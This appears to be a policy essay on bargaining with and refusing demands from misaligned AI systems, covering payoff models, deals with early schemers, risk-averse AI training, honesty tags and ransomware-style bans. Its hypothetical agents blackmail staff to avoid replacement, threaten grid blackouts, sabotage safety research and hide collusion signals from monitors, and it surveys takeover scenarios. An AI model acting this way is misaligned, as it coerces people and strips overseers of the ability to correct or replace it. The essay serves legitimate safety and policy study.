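In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the argument as a game in which people and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include switching the AI off or retraining it, while an attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from interfering.

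| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. People do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

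The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how they rank. If attacking a peaceful AI were worth only 2,500 to people, perhaps because they would lose its useful work, they would not attack as long as they expected the AI not to attack either. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and limit their model to AIs of very roughly human ability. A developer can switch off a weaker AI, and a much stronger one may have nothing to fear from people.

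### Giving the AI something to lose

In the earlier example, an AI facing certain replacement could make a threat with a 30 percent chance of winning something it valued at 100. The threat was worth 30 to the AI, and doing nothing was worth zero. Now suppose the developer promises every retiring model a payment that the model values at 40, and withholds it from any model that makes a threat. Behaving well is then worth 40 to the AI, which is more than the 30 it could expect from the threat.

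This works only if the AI believes the promise. If it thinks it has only a 75 percent chance of being paid, behaving well is worth 30 to it, no more than the threat. The AI also has to value the payment, and money is useless to a deleted model unless somebody will spend it on something the model cared about. The payment can also fail if the AI expects to gain more from a threat than the developer assumed. A payment of 40 isn't enough if the AI expects threats to succeed 45 percent of the time, or if it can collect the money and then make the threat.

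Refusing threats makes the promise more effective. If the developer's record of refusal cuts the threat's chance of success from 30 to 10 percent, the threat is worth only 10 to the AI. The AI will then behave well even if it sees a 30 percent chance of being paid, because the promise is worth 12 (30 percent of 40).

However, the developer should not base the payment on how much the AI's threat is worth. If it always paid 10 more than that, an AI that raised its chance of success from 30 to 50 percent would raise its payment from 40 to 60, and the developer would be paying protection money. If the developer fixes the payment in advance and offers harmless models the same terms, no AI can earn more by becoming more dangerous.

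### Paying weak AIs to give themselves up

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 Redwood Research proposal by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, concerns misaligned AIs that are too weak to seize power. A schemer here is an AI that hides its misalignment and quietly works against its developer. The proposal opens with a story set in 2028. A model that can do the work of software engineers is misaligned but knows it can't take over, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research unnoticed. Nine months later the developer releases a more capable model, which is also misaligned and does take over. If the first model had confessed, the developer might have been more careful with the second.

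The first model might well have accepted an offer. Redwood Research has in mind AIs with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining much control over the future. Such an AI expects a more capable successor to replace it soon, and the successor may have quite different goals. The AI can agree terms with people now. If it instead helped the successor take over, it could only hope for a reward, because it can't agree terms with an AI that doesn't exist yet.

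The AI might show how it deceives its monitors, stop sabotaging research, point out security flaws, or reveal the signals its copies use to cooperate in secret. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees spend it on anything legal and harmless that the AI wants. Most of the money would stay in escrow until researchers had tools good enough to tell whether the AI had kept its word. An AI that wants its reward soon would find this delay unattractive. A deal with one copy also may not bind the others. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, so that every copy knows about it.

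Researchers have tried trading with an AI on a small scale. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, hoping it would stop lying to them. In some versions they added up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time and that the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money changed Claude's behaviour no more than an offer to take its objection to Fish.

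So for this model, a hearing worked as well as a payment. That is encouraging for developers, since hearings require few resources. The result is less informative about an AI that wants something its developer would never grant, even after hearing its objections.

### Paying AIs that dislike risk

Some AIs might want more than anyone would give them. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over, and values resources strictly in proportion to their amount. It would prefer a deal to a takeover attempt only if people offered it more than half the resources in the universe, and it would be right to doubt that people would keep that promise.

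Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a way round this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Developers would train AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. In the main example, the value the AI places on having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value the AI places on x dollars, 1 − e^(−0.01x), never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of taking over, and r its estimate of the chance that people will pay as promised. If a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, a payment of x dollars is enough when r(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than p. This means x must be more than 100 × ln(r / (r − p)), if r is greater than p.

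| AI's chance of taking over (p) | AI's trust that people will pay (r) | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | about $394 |
| 50% | 90% | about $81 |
| 20% | 90% | about $25 |
| 50% | 50% or less | no payment is enough |

The first row is Forethought's example, and the others use the same formula. Spread over time, $394 is about 10 cents a day. Even an AI ten thousand times less averse to risk would need only about $1,000 a day, which a very capable AI could easily earn for its employer.

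The formula also applies to extortion. This AI would prefer a guaranteed $36 to a 30 percent chance of extorting any amount, even a billion dollars. Criminals would also find the AI hard to recruit. If it is no more than 50 percent confident that they will pay, it will turn down their offer of the whole universe for $394 that it is 51 percent confident other people will pay.

But a risk-averse AI might be drawn to small, safe threats. If 95 percent of victims gave in to demands for $500, it would rather extort them than work for a wage it was only half sure of receiving. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a similar danger with theft, where an overly risk-averse AI steals $10 with near certainty instead of earning more with less certainty. People who employed risk-averse AIs would therefore have to be especially firm in refusing small demands, which victims find easiest to meet.

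Nobody knows yet whether the training would work. One method is to offer the AI real gambles, such as a choice between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10, reward it for choosing as the formula recommends, and let it spend its winnings. In Forethought's early experiments, the caution that models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. An AI might still behave differently if it had a real opportunity to take over the world, and researchers can't safely create one to find out. The method also gives no protection against an AI so powerful that it trusts its chances of success more than it trusts any promise.

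### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. They don't think a right not to be shut down would prevent conflict, because it would benefit the AI only at people's expense, and people could hardly promise to keep respecting it as the AI became more dangerous. A contract not to attack each other would be no better, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

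Proponents of letting AIs enforce contracts hope for many ordinary bargains between AIs and people. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. At present it can't enforce such a bargain, and its owner could confiscate the computing time. If the AI could go to court, both sides would gain from each exchange and expect to gain from the next one.

In the game above, suppose peaceful trade adds 2,500 to each side's 3,000, and an attack by either side ends the trade. Each side now gets 5,500 by leaving a peaceful partner alone and still gets 5,000 by attacking it, so peace can last. But a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. With these numbers, trade gives both sides a good reason to keep the peace, but fear of an attack could still start a fight.

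Owning property would also make AIs easier to punish, since a court could seize it. But an AI with its own money can rent computers from other companies, which weakens its developer's control over it. Some experts worry that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues in reply that courts constantly weigh one person's rights against another's, and finds no substantive legal obstacle to an off-switch for AIs that have rights. Procedure could still matter a lot, because if due process required a hearing before a shutdown, a coercive AI would have until the hearing to make its threats.

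### When is an offer a threat?

Some people who favour trading with misaligned AIs discuss a harder case, in which an AI tells its developer that it would like to take over the world. It thinks it has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and a further 10 percent chance of destroying everything by accident. It offers not to try if people agree to give it a quarter of the world's resources and not to delete it.

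Suppose the whole future is worth 100. If the AI makes its attempt, people have a 70 percent chance of keeping everything, which is worth 70 to them, and the attempt is worth 20 to the AI. Under the proposed split, people get 75 and the AI gets 25. Any share for the AI between 20 and 30 would leave both sides better off than a fight. If the developer could show the AI defences that reduced its real chance of success to 5 percent, that range would fall to between 5 and 15.

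An AI that says it will attempt a takeover unless it gets a deal may not be making a threat by Schelling's definition, though few people would call its offer a trade either. If the AI expects its developer to delete it anyway, it has something to gain from the attempt, so it is only reporting what it will do if there is no deal.

One test is whether people end up better off than if the AI had never existed. They don't, because they have 75 instead of 100. Another test is whether they end up better off than if the AI had never approached them, and they do, because it would have attacked without warning and left them with 70. The two tests give the same answer for a kidnapper, who does no harm without approaching anybody, but different answers for an AI that already has the means and motive to attack. The first comparison is a strong reason not to build the AI, but the second is more useful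 for deciding what to do about it once it exists.

Another test is whether the AI acquired its power to do harm in order to bargain with it. An AI that planted hidden ways into the power grid to gain leverage would meet this test, but one that could take over only because its developer had put it in charge of the data centres would not. An AI that knows nobody will make concessions in response to such power has less reason to acquire it, but refusing concessions does nothing about power the AI would have had anyway.

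| What the AI does | Are people better off than if it had never existed? | Did it acquire power to harm in order to bargain? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts a hospital's appointments for computing time | Yes | No |
| Copies patient records and demands money | No | Yes |
| Proposes the split, with power it gained through its assigned work | No | No |
| Offers a new vaccine, plus a promise not to use flaws it planted in the hospital's software | Yes, if the vaccine is good enough | Yes |

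Both tests count the first case as a trade and the second as extortion, but they give different results for the other two. The proposed split is more like a peace settlement between enemies. People might reasonably accept such a settlement if having a quarter of the world's resources wouldn't make the AI's next attempt much more likely to succeed, but that is a large assumption.

The vaccine offer combines a trade with a threat, and the sensible response is to separate them. The hospital can pay a fair price for the vaccine and nothing for the promise. If the AI will only sell the two together, the hospital has to either give up the vaccine or reward the AI for planting the flaws.

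The second test depends on the AI's motive, which the AI can lie about. It can also pass an AI that it should fail. An AI might gather power in order to take over, find that its chances are poor, and offer a deal instead. It would pass because it didn't gather the power in order to bargain. But if people accept the deal, the next AI will learn that it can still get something from a failed plot. It would be safer to ask whether the AI took power that nobody had given it, which investigators can at least look for in its logs.

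### Would payment encourage misalignment and blackmail?

Paying AIs to confess to scheming may give them a reason to scheme. Transformer describes a hypothetical offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, and an AI could respond by scheming and saving the evidence. Redwood Research would pay only AIs that really had been scheming. This stops honest AIs from inventing confessions, but it also means that only dishonest ones get paid. A cut-off date would help by limiting the offer to what an AI did before hearing of it.

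Forethought's solution is to pay every AI a wage, whether or not it is aligned. Little would be wasted, because an aligned AI would spend the money on things people value anyway. People might also learn about a misaligned AI's goals from what it bought. This seems the better approach for everyday good behaviour, though developers may still need to offer something extra for a confession. Salib also doubts that confessing would be worthwhile for the AI, since its developer would probably respond by modifying it or holding it back.

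The next AI may also ask for whatever the last one got. If three AIs in turn each take a quarter of what people have left, people keep 42 percent. One reply is that people who keep building misaligned AIs after the first such deal are to blame for what they lose. A more helpful reply is that the early deals are meant to produce evidence and research that make later ones unnecessary, and Redwood Research thinks paying one or a few early schemers may be enough. But the company that makes the first deal may not build the next AI, and its competitors may learn nothing from the deal.

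A misaligned AI might also save its wages and spend them on a rebellion. *Risk-Averse AIs* answers that the sums would be too small to help it much. AIs may soon run companies and advise governments, and another 10 cents a day would add very little to that power. Forethought compares the payments to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals. The wine hardly helps them stage a coup, and it may make them less inclined to try.

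The most worrying objection is that a reputation for making deals invites blackmail. Even supporters of such deals admit that the line between trading and extortion is often blurry, and that they have no new way to draw it. They say any system for making deals has to reward honest bargaining without rewarding invented threats. A small wage fixed in advance can meet that condition, but the deal with the AI that wants a quarter of the world can't, because what the AI can demand depends on how dangerous people believe it to be. The AI can easily claim a 20 percent chance of taking over. If it could persuade people that the real figure was 21 percent, it could hold out for roughly another hundredth of the world's resources.

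People can avoid much of this danger by deciding what they will buy, and at what price, before any AI asks. The hospital's director could pay an agent the posted rate for sorting appointments and refuse to pay more when it brings up the patient records.

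## What would a policy of refusing AI demands require?

No AI company, government or international body appears to have adopted a rule against giving in to threats from AI systems. The nearest equivalents are the laws that a few governments have passed or are preparing against paying ransomware gangs. A rule for AI would be harder to write, because an AI may demand something other than money and may not believe what people tell it.

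*When AI makes you an offer you can't refuse* (Goodwin, 2026), a column for Canadian lawyers, moves Anthropic's blackmail test to a law firm. A partner decides to replace the firm's AI system, and it threatens to publish evidence of his affair unless he changes his mind. Suppose instead that the secrets belong to the IT manager in charge of the replacement, and that the system writes only to her. She could cancel the replacement without telling anyone why.

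### Which demands does the policy cover?

A ban on paying ransoms wouldn't help the IT manager, because the agent doesn't want money. Florida's ban comes closer than most to covering this case. It forbids state and local agencies from "complying with or paying" ransomware demands, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware*, and complying could include meeting a demand for something other than money. North Carolina's law, *State entities and ransomware payments*, applies to attackers who encrypt data and then make the victim an offer. An agent that only threatened to publish emails would probably fall outside it.

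The firm's rule should therefore cover anything someone demands under threat, including more time, computing power or access to files. It should also apply whether the threat comes from a person or an AI, since the IT manager may be unable to tell which wrote the message.

But a rule this broad could forbid too much. Suppose the agent finds that a partner has been stealing from a client, and says it will tell the regulator unless he returns the money. He ought to return it anyway, and the firm shouldn't stop him because an AI asked first. The rule needs to forbid only concessions that the firm would not otherwise have made. (The line between a threat and an honest offer raises similar problems.)

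This creates a loophole. If the new system fails its tests on Thursday, the firm has a good reason to postpone the replacement, but nobody can be sure that the threat didn't affect the decision. The firm could treat any change in the agent's favour as a concession until someone who hasn't been threatened has checked the reason for it.

North Carolina also forbids its agencies to communicate with the attackers. The law firm could hardly do the same, because the agent handles the firm's email and would see almost anything the staff wrote. A better rule would let only one trained person talk to the agent, while everyone else discussed the threat by phone or in person.

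The rule also can't help if the agent makes no demand. Goodwin notes that in Anthropic's simulations, the model sometimes sent the compromising emails to the whole company without negotiating.

### Who has the authority to refuse?

The law firm can bind its own staff, but not the developer that supplies the agent. If the IT manager refuses, the agent might write to one of the developer's engineers and ask to keep running there. The firm would need a contract requiring the developer to refuse too.

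Rival developers might not refuse, though. Suppose five developers run similar models and one of them always concedes. If the models couldn't tell the developers apart, each would expect a threat to work one time in five, which is often enough for a coercer that loses almost nothing by trying. But a model can usually identify its developer, so the four that refuse might still deter their own models.

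Refusing would not protect four developers if a fifth gave a coercive AI a copy of its weights to run on outside computers, because the copy could then threaten anyone. A developer afraid of losing its best model to a blackout or a leak might make that concession even if the others had all promised not to. Only a government could forbid it, and the ban would apply only within that government's territory.

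Ransom bans have a milder form of this problem. Lawmakers in North Carolina and Pennsylvania suggested that hackers would respond to a ban by targeting other states, according to JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard*. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) records that respondents to a British consultation on banning payments worried that multinational companies would pay through their foreign offices. The British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that his government was discussing similar bans with allies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*.

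A joint refusal by several countries would need preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that RAND ran with current and former officials and policy analysts. The participants played the US president's senior national security advisers during an attack by AI agents that had spread around the world. In every exercise, they said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that a private line to Beijing, set up before the crisis, would help. Governments that wanted to refuse together would need the same contacts, although the participants weren't discussing a no-concessions policy.

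Authority also matters when people only talk to the AI. A developer can discuss its own plans for a model, but it can't promise that a government will leave the model alone, or that the next chief executive will. A government that took the danger seriously would probably object to a company bargaining alone with such an AI. The policy should state when the company has to hand the conversation over to the government.

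### How can the policy stop people from conceding?

Britain is preparing to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced the plan on 3 December. The ban is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in a National Security Bill.

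The UK government has also dropped its plan to make victims outside the ban give notice before paying, which would have let it block payments to criminals under sanctions (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Victims will now have to disclose a payment only after making it. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and again after 28 days.

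North Carolina was the first US state to ban public bodies from paying ransoms, and Florida followed in July 2022, according to Connell Foley's *Two States Now Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms* and McDermott Will & Emery. Tennessee had also restricted payments by July 2024, when Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024) noted that American law generally left private companies free to pay, although federal sanctions forbid some payments. Ohio instead passed a law in 2025 that requires state agencies to get approval from legislative officials before paying, according to Thompson Hine's *Ohio Enacts Law Regulating Ransomware Payments and Cybersecurity* (2025).

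| Place | Whom the law binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (planned) | Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure | Paying a ransom |
| North Carolina | State agencies and local governments | Paying, or communicating with the attacker |
| Florida | State agencies and local governments | Paying, or complying with the demand |
| Ohio | State agencies | Paying without approval from legislative officials |

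A legal ban is a stronger commitment than a company's own policy. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity* that about 52 percent of British businesses have a rule or policy against paying ransoms. He added that nobody has an authoritative figure for how many victims pay, because so many attacks go unreported. A gang has no good way to learn whether the businesses with such a policy follow it.

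The British plan has its own weakness, which is that attackers may not know whether a victim is allowed to pay. The government will tell organisations that it considers them critical, but for security reasons it won't publish the full list. A gang will know that a school isn't allowed to pay, but it may not know about a private company that runs part of a port. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who didn't know, and the government's spokesperson didn't respond. Even so, the ban could reduce the gangs' income.

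Penalties are another difficulty. In the British consultation, 44 percent of respondents favoured civil penalties for breaking the ban and 31 percent favoured criminal ones (they could choose both). Some warned that any penalty would punish victims a second time and encourage them to hide attacks.

The law firm would soon have trouble enforcing a policy of refusal with penalties. Suppose exposure of her affair would do the IT manager 10 units of harm, and the firm discovers only one secret concession in ten. The penalty would have to do her more than 100 units of harm to deter her from giving in, and no employer can do anything to her that is ten times worse than having her affair made public.

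Secret concessions to an AI may also be harder to find than ransoms, because a ransom leaves a payment for an auditor to notice. The IT manager can concede by writing "compatibility problems, postponed until spring". The firm could have someone outside her department review every postponed replacement and every increase in an agent's access, using records that the agent can't edit. It could also promise not to discipline anyone who reports a blackmail attempt, whatever the secret is.

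The firm would do even better to take the decision away from her. It could set the old agent's access to expire on Friday unless two other people renewed it. She then couldn't give in by herself, like a clerk at a bank with a time lock. The firm would have to tell the agent about this before the agent made any threat.

Britain now plans to require most private ransomware victims only to report after the fact. That would be a poor model for the most dangerous concessions to an AI. Nobody can reliably recall a copy of an AI's weights after 72 hours, so a developer's staff should need approval before they hand one over.

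### How would an AI learn of the policy and believe it?

A developer can tell a model about the policy through its training text or its instructions, and some models can read about it on the web. Persuading the model that the policy is real is harder, because developers routinely invent situations to see how a model behaves, as Anthropic did with the story of Kyle's affair. A model that reads "this company never gives in to blackmail" may reasonably suspect that the company, the policy and the blackmail victim are all fictional.

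Lukas Finnveden proposed a remedy in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. A developer would choose a string of characters and promise always to tell its models the truth when the string was present. The developer could still deceive them in ordinary tests by leaving the string out. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns the idea into rules a company could adopt. Forethought calls the draft a rough research note and isn't sure this is the best approach.

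Under the draft, the company marks a trustworthy statement by putting it between two "honesty tags". It trains its models to recognise the tags and reject close imitations. Only a few designated staff may use the tags, and filters remove them from anything customers type. The company logs every use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter. The company also promises not to punish employees who reveal violations.

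There are two exceptions. False statements may appear between tags in a model's early training text, so that the model can read what people have written about the policy, including complaints. The company may also test a model with false tagged statements if the model has to withstand any input and the tags can't be filtered out, but it must first train that model not to trust tagged statements.

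Forethought wants the training text to include the company's internal discussions of the policy and its records of using the tags, with examples of violations left in. This would give a model more evidence than a promise alone. The model might still suspect that the company had forged this material, but Forethought thinks advanced models may be able to recognise real discussions, or may doubt that anyone would bother to fake so many.

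The draft also restricts what the company can do when it isn't using the tags. The company's ordinary models should know about the policy and think of it when someone offers them a deal. If researchers create a version that doesn't know about the policy, they must not make it a fake offer of cooperation. The company says it intends to compensate AIs for harm they suffer by helping people, though it makes no firm commitment. It also saves the weights of every model it has deployed, unless the model asks it not to.

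All of this is meant to help people make offers, but a developer could use the same tags to announce a refusal. The announcement would show that the developer was sincere, but not that it would keep its word, since even sincere pledges can fail under pressure. The model would therefore also need a record of earlier threats and how the developer responded to them.

The law firm couldn't use the tags itself, because it is a customer and the filters would remove them. It would need the developer to tell the model, between tags, that customers with a no-concessions policy do cancel an agent's access on schedule. The developer would have to check that this was true first.

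The tags would also be useless with an AI that had escaped its developer's control, since nobody would filter what it read and anyone could copy the tags. A digital signature might work better, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Finnveden considered signatures for ordinary models but knew of no way for a language model to check one without outside tools, which its developer could tamper with. An AI running on its own computers would have its own tools. The signature would prove who wrote the message, but not that the message was true.

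How a firm announces the policy may matter too. Goodwin reports that Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to desperation and helps to cause blackmail. If he has described the finding correctly, a firm would do well to explain the policy, and what happens to old agents, when it first installs an agent, instead of sending a stern warning the day before it replaces the agent. Goodwin advises lawyers to "play nice" and starts each day by asking his own AI agent how it is doing, which seems unlikely to achieve much by itself.

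### Who is making the threat, and is it real?

The IT manager has received a message from the agent's account. The agent may have decided to write it, or a colleague who prefers the old system may have told it to. An outsider could also have hidden instructions in an ordinary email, and the agent followed them as if they came from the firm.

A firm can refuse a demand before it knows whether a colleague or an AI agent is responsible, provided that its policy covers demands from both. Its next steps do depend on who is responsible, because replacing the agent won't solve the problem if a colleague is behind the demand, and accusing the colleague would be a serious mistake if the agent acted alone.

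The firm can start by cutting the agent's connections and seeing whether the messages stop. If they continue, someone or something else is sending them. The firm can also show the same emails to an isolated copy of the agent. If the copy makes the same threat, that is evidence against the agent, but somebody would still have to search the emails for hidden instructions, because the copy would follow those too. The firm should also find out whether the agent can email outsiders. If it can't, and hasn't already copied the IT manager's messages elsewhere, it may be unable to carry out the threat.

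Mistakes about who is responsible would matter far more to a government. In the RAND exercises, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants didn't learn until a later round that AI agents had carried it out. Smith and colleagues found that participants' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if it was China, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was an AI outside anyone's control. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps useful in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

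The AI in that exercise never communicated, so the participants had no demand to refuse. They still wanted to understand its motives and know how to talk to it. They suggested writing rules of engagement for such an AI in advance, and a no-concessions policy could be one of those rules.

### How can people reduce the harm from refusing?

The law firm's partners made a mistake before the agent wrote to anyone, when they discussed its replacement in emails that it could read. They could have restricted the agent's access first and announced the replacement afterwards. An agent that schedules appointments doesn't need to read every employee's messages, and it shouldn't be able to send files outside the firm without approval.

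The firm can also make publication less harmful. Suppose publishing the emails would do 10 units of harm and keeping the old agent would do 4. If the firm gives the IT manager time to speak to her family first and gets most copies taken down, the harm from publication might fall to 3. Refusing is then the better choice even if nobody ever makes another threat, so the firm no longer needs much willpower to keep to its policy. The firm also needs staff who can do the agent's work for a few weeks, or it may keep the agent just because nobody else can do the work.

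A ban without this kind of preparation can hurt those it applies to. JD Supra points out that public agencies without backups may be unable to recover their data if they can't pay. The British government plans to spend £90 million alongside its ban, but the money is meant to help small and medium-sized businesses, many of which the ban won't cover.

Preparation matters most for an AI that has already spread beyond anyone's control, because people would have few good ways to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND analysis, examines three options that might work worldwide and that the United States could attempt on its own.

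The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, since even ordinary buildings provide some shielding. The explosions could wreck the power supplies that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war.

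The United States could also try to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of its address system are American. If all 12 switched off their servers, most people couldn't find websites after about a day, but the AI could still connect using numerical addresses. Disconnecting 10 or 20 of the largest exchanges and some important undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, though the AI might find other routes. Any shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to remove the AI.

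The last option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer considers programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the resources the AI needs, and specialised AIs that would find and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, but they don't exist yet, and an AI that could defeat another might itself be hard to control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three would be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and planning. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he expects both to be important. On his analysis, a government that refused such an AI's demands would have little to fall back on if the AI carried out its threat.

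Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is more hopeful about preparation. He would start with narrow measures, such as isolating one system, and shut down networks or power supplies only if those failed. Officials will be more willing to order a shutdown, or to refuse a demand, if they know that supplies of food, medicine and electricity can survive the consequences. He also argues that an AI would be less likely to attempt a takeover if it couldn't be sure of surviving the response, which is plausible but untested. Even after the AI was contained, dormant copies might remain on other machines.

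### Who may grant exceptions?

In the British consultation, 43 percent of respondents wanted exceptions to the ransom ban and 40 percent didn't. Those in favour mostly wanted them for threats to life, national security or essential services. Jarvis said in 2025 that the government was considering national security exemptions so that nobody would face "an invidious choice between a hospital shutting down or going to jail". The announcement a year later described an outright ban for infrastructure operators and mentioned no exemptions.

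American lawmakers have tried moving the decision to pay a ransom from the victim, who is under the most pressure, to someone else. Ohio's agencies have to ask legislative officials before paying. A bill that the Pennsylvania Senate approved in 2022 would have allowed public money to be used for a ransom only if the governor had declared a disaster emergency and authorised the payment. A public declaration also makes it hard to concede in secret, though other extortionists learn from it what kind of threat succeeded.

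The law firm might give the decision to its senior partner and an outside lawyer, unless the agent had threatened one of them. They shouldn't make exceptions for embarrassment, or every secret in the firm's email would become useful to the next blackmailer. But if the IT manager's secret were her home address, which she was hiding from a violent former husband, they could reasonably keep the old agent running for three days while she moved. They should write down the reason, set an end date, and give the agent no new access in the meantime.

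### If the AI controls a power grid

Suppose instead that the agent runs a regional power grid and threatens to black out the region unless the operator cancels plans to replace it. The demand is the same as the one to the law firm, but the operator can't accept a long blackout on behalf of millions of people. The government would have to decide, probably within hours and after talking to neighbouring regions that share the supply. Britain's planned ban would cover the grid's operator, but it is a ban on ransomware payments, so it probably wouldn't stop the operator from cancelling the replacement.

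The law firm's expiry date would also be dangerous here. If the old agent's access ended on Friday and the new system wasn't ready, nobody would be running the grid. The operator can use an automatic expiry date only if its engineers can take over by hand.

Whether the government should refuse may depend on how quickly engineers can restore power by hand. Suppose that refusing raises the chance of a blackout by 20 percentage points, and that conceding would do 500 units of harm, including harm from the later demands it invites. If a blackout would last for weeks and do 10,000 units of harm, refusing adds 2,000 units of harm on average, so by the victim's test the government should concede. If engineers can restore power by hand within a day, and the harm from a blackout falls to 1,000 units, refusing adds only 200 on average and the government should refuse.

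Participants in the RAND exercises wanted to shut down particular machines and infrastructure without shutting down everything, but thought the US government had little ability to do so. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an AI that controls the software could disable a software switch.

If the operator isn't ready, the government may have to grant an exception. It could postpone the replacement for a month while engineers prepared to run the grid by hand, and then go ahead. An open-ended postponement would be much worse, because it would leave the grid under the control of an AI that had just learned its threats work.

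The government might be tempted to promise the agent that it could stay and then replace it anyway. Forethought's draft policy wouldn't forbid the developer from helping with this lie, as long as the agent knew about the policy and the message contained no honesty tags. But an agent that knew about the tags could insist that the promise appear inside them. The developer would then have to either admit that it was bluffing or break the rule that gives its other models a reason to believe it.
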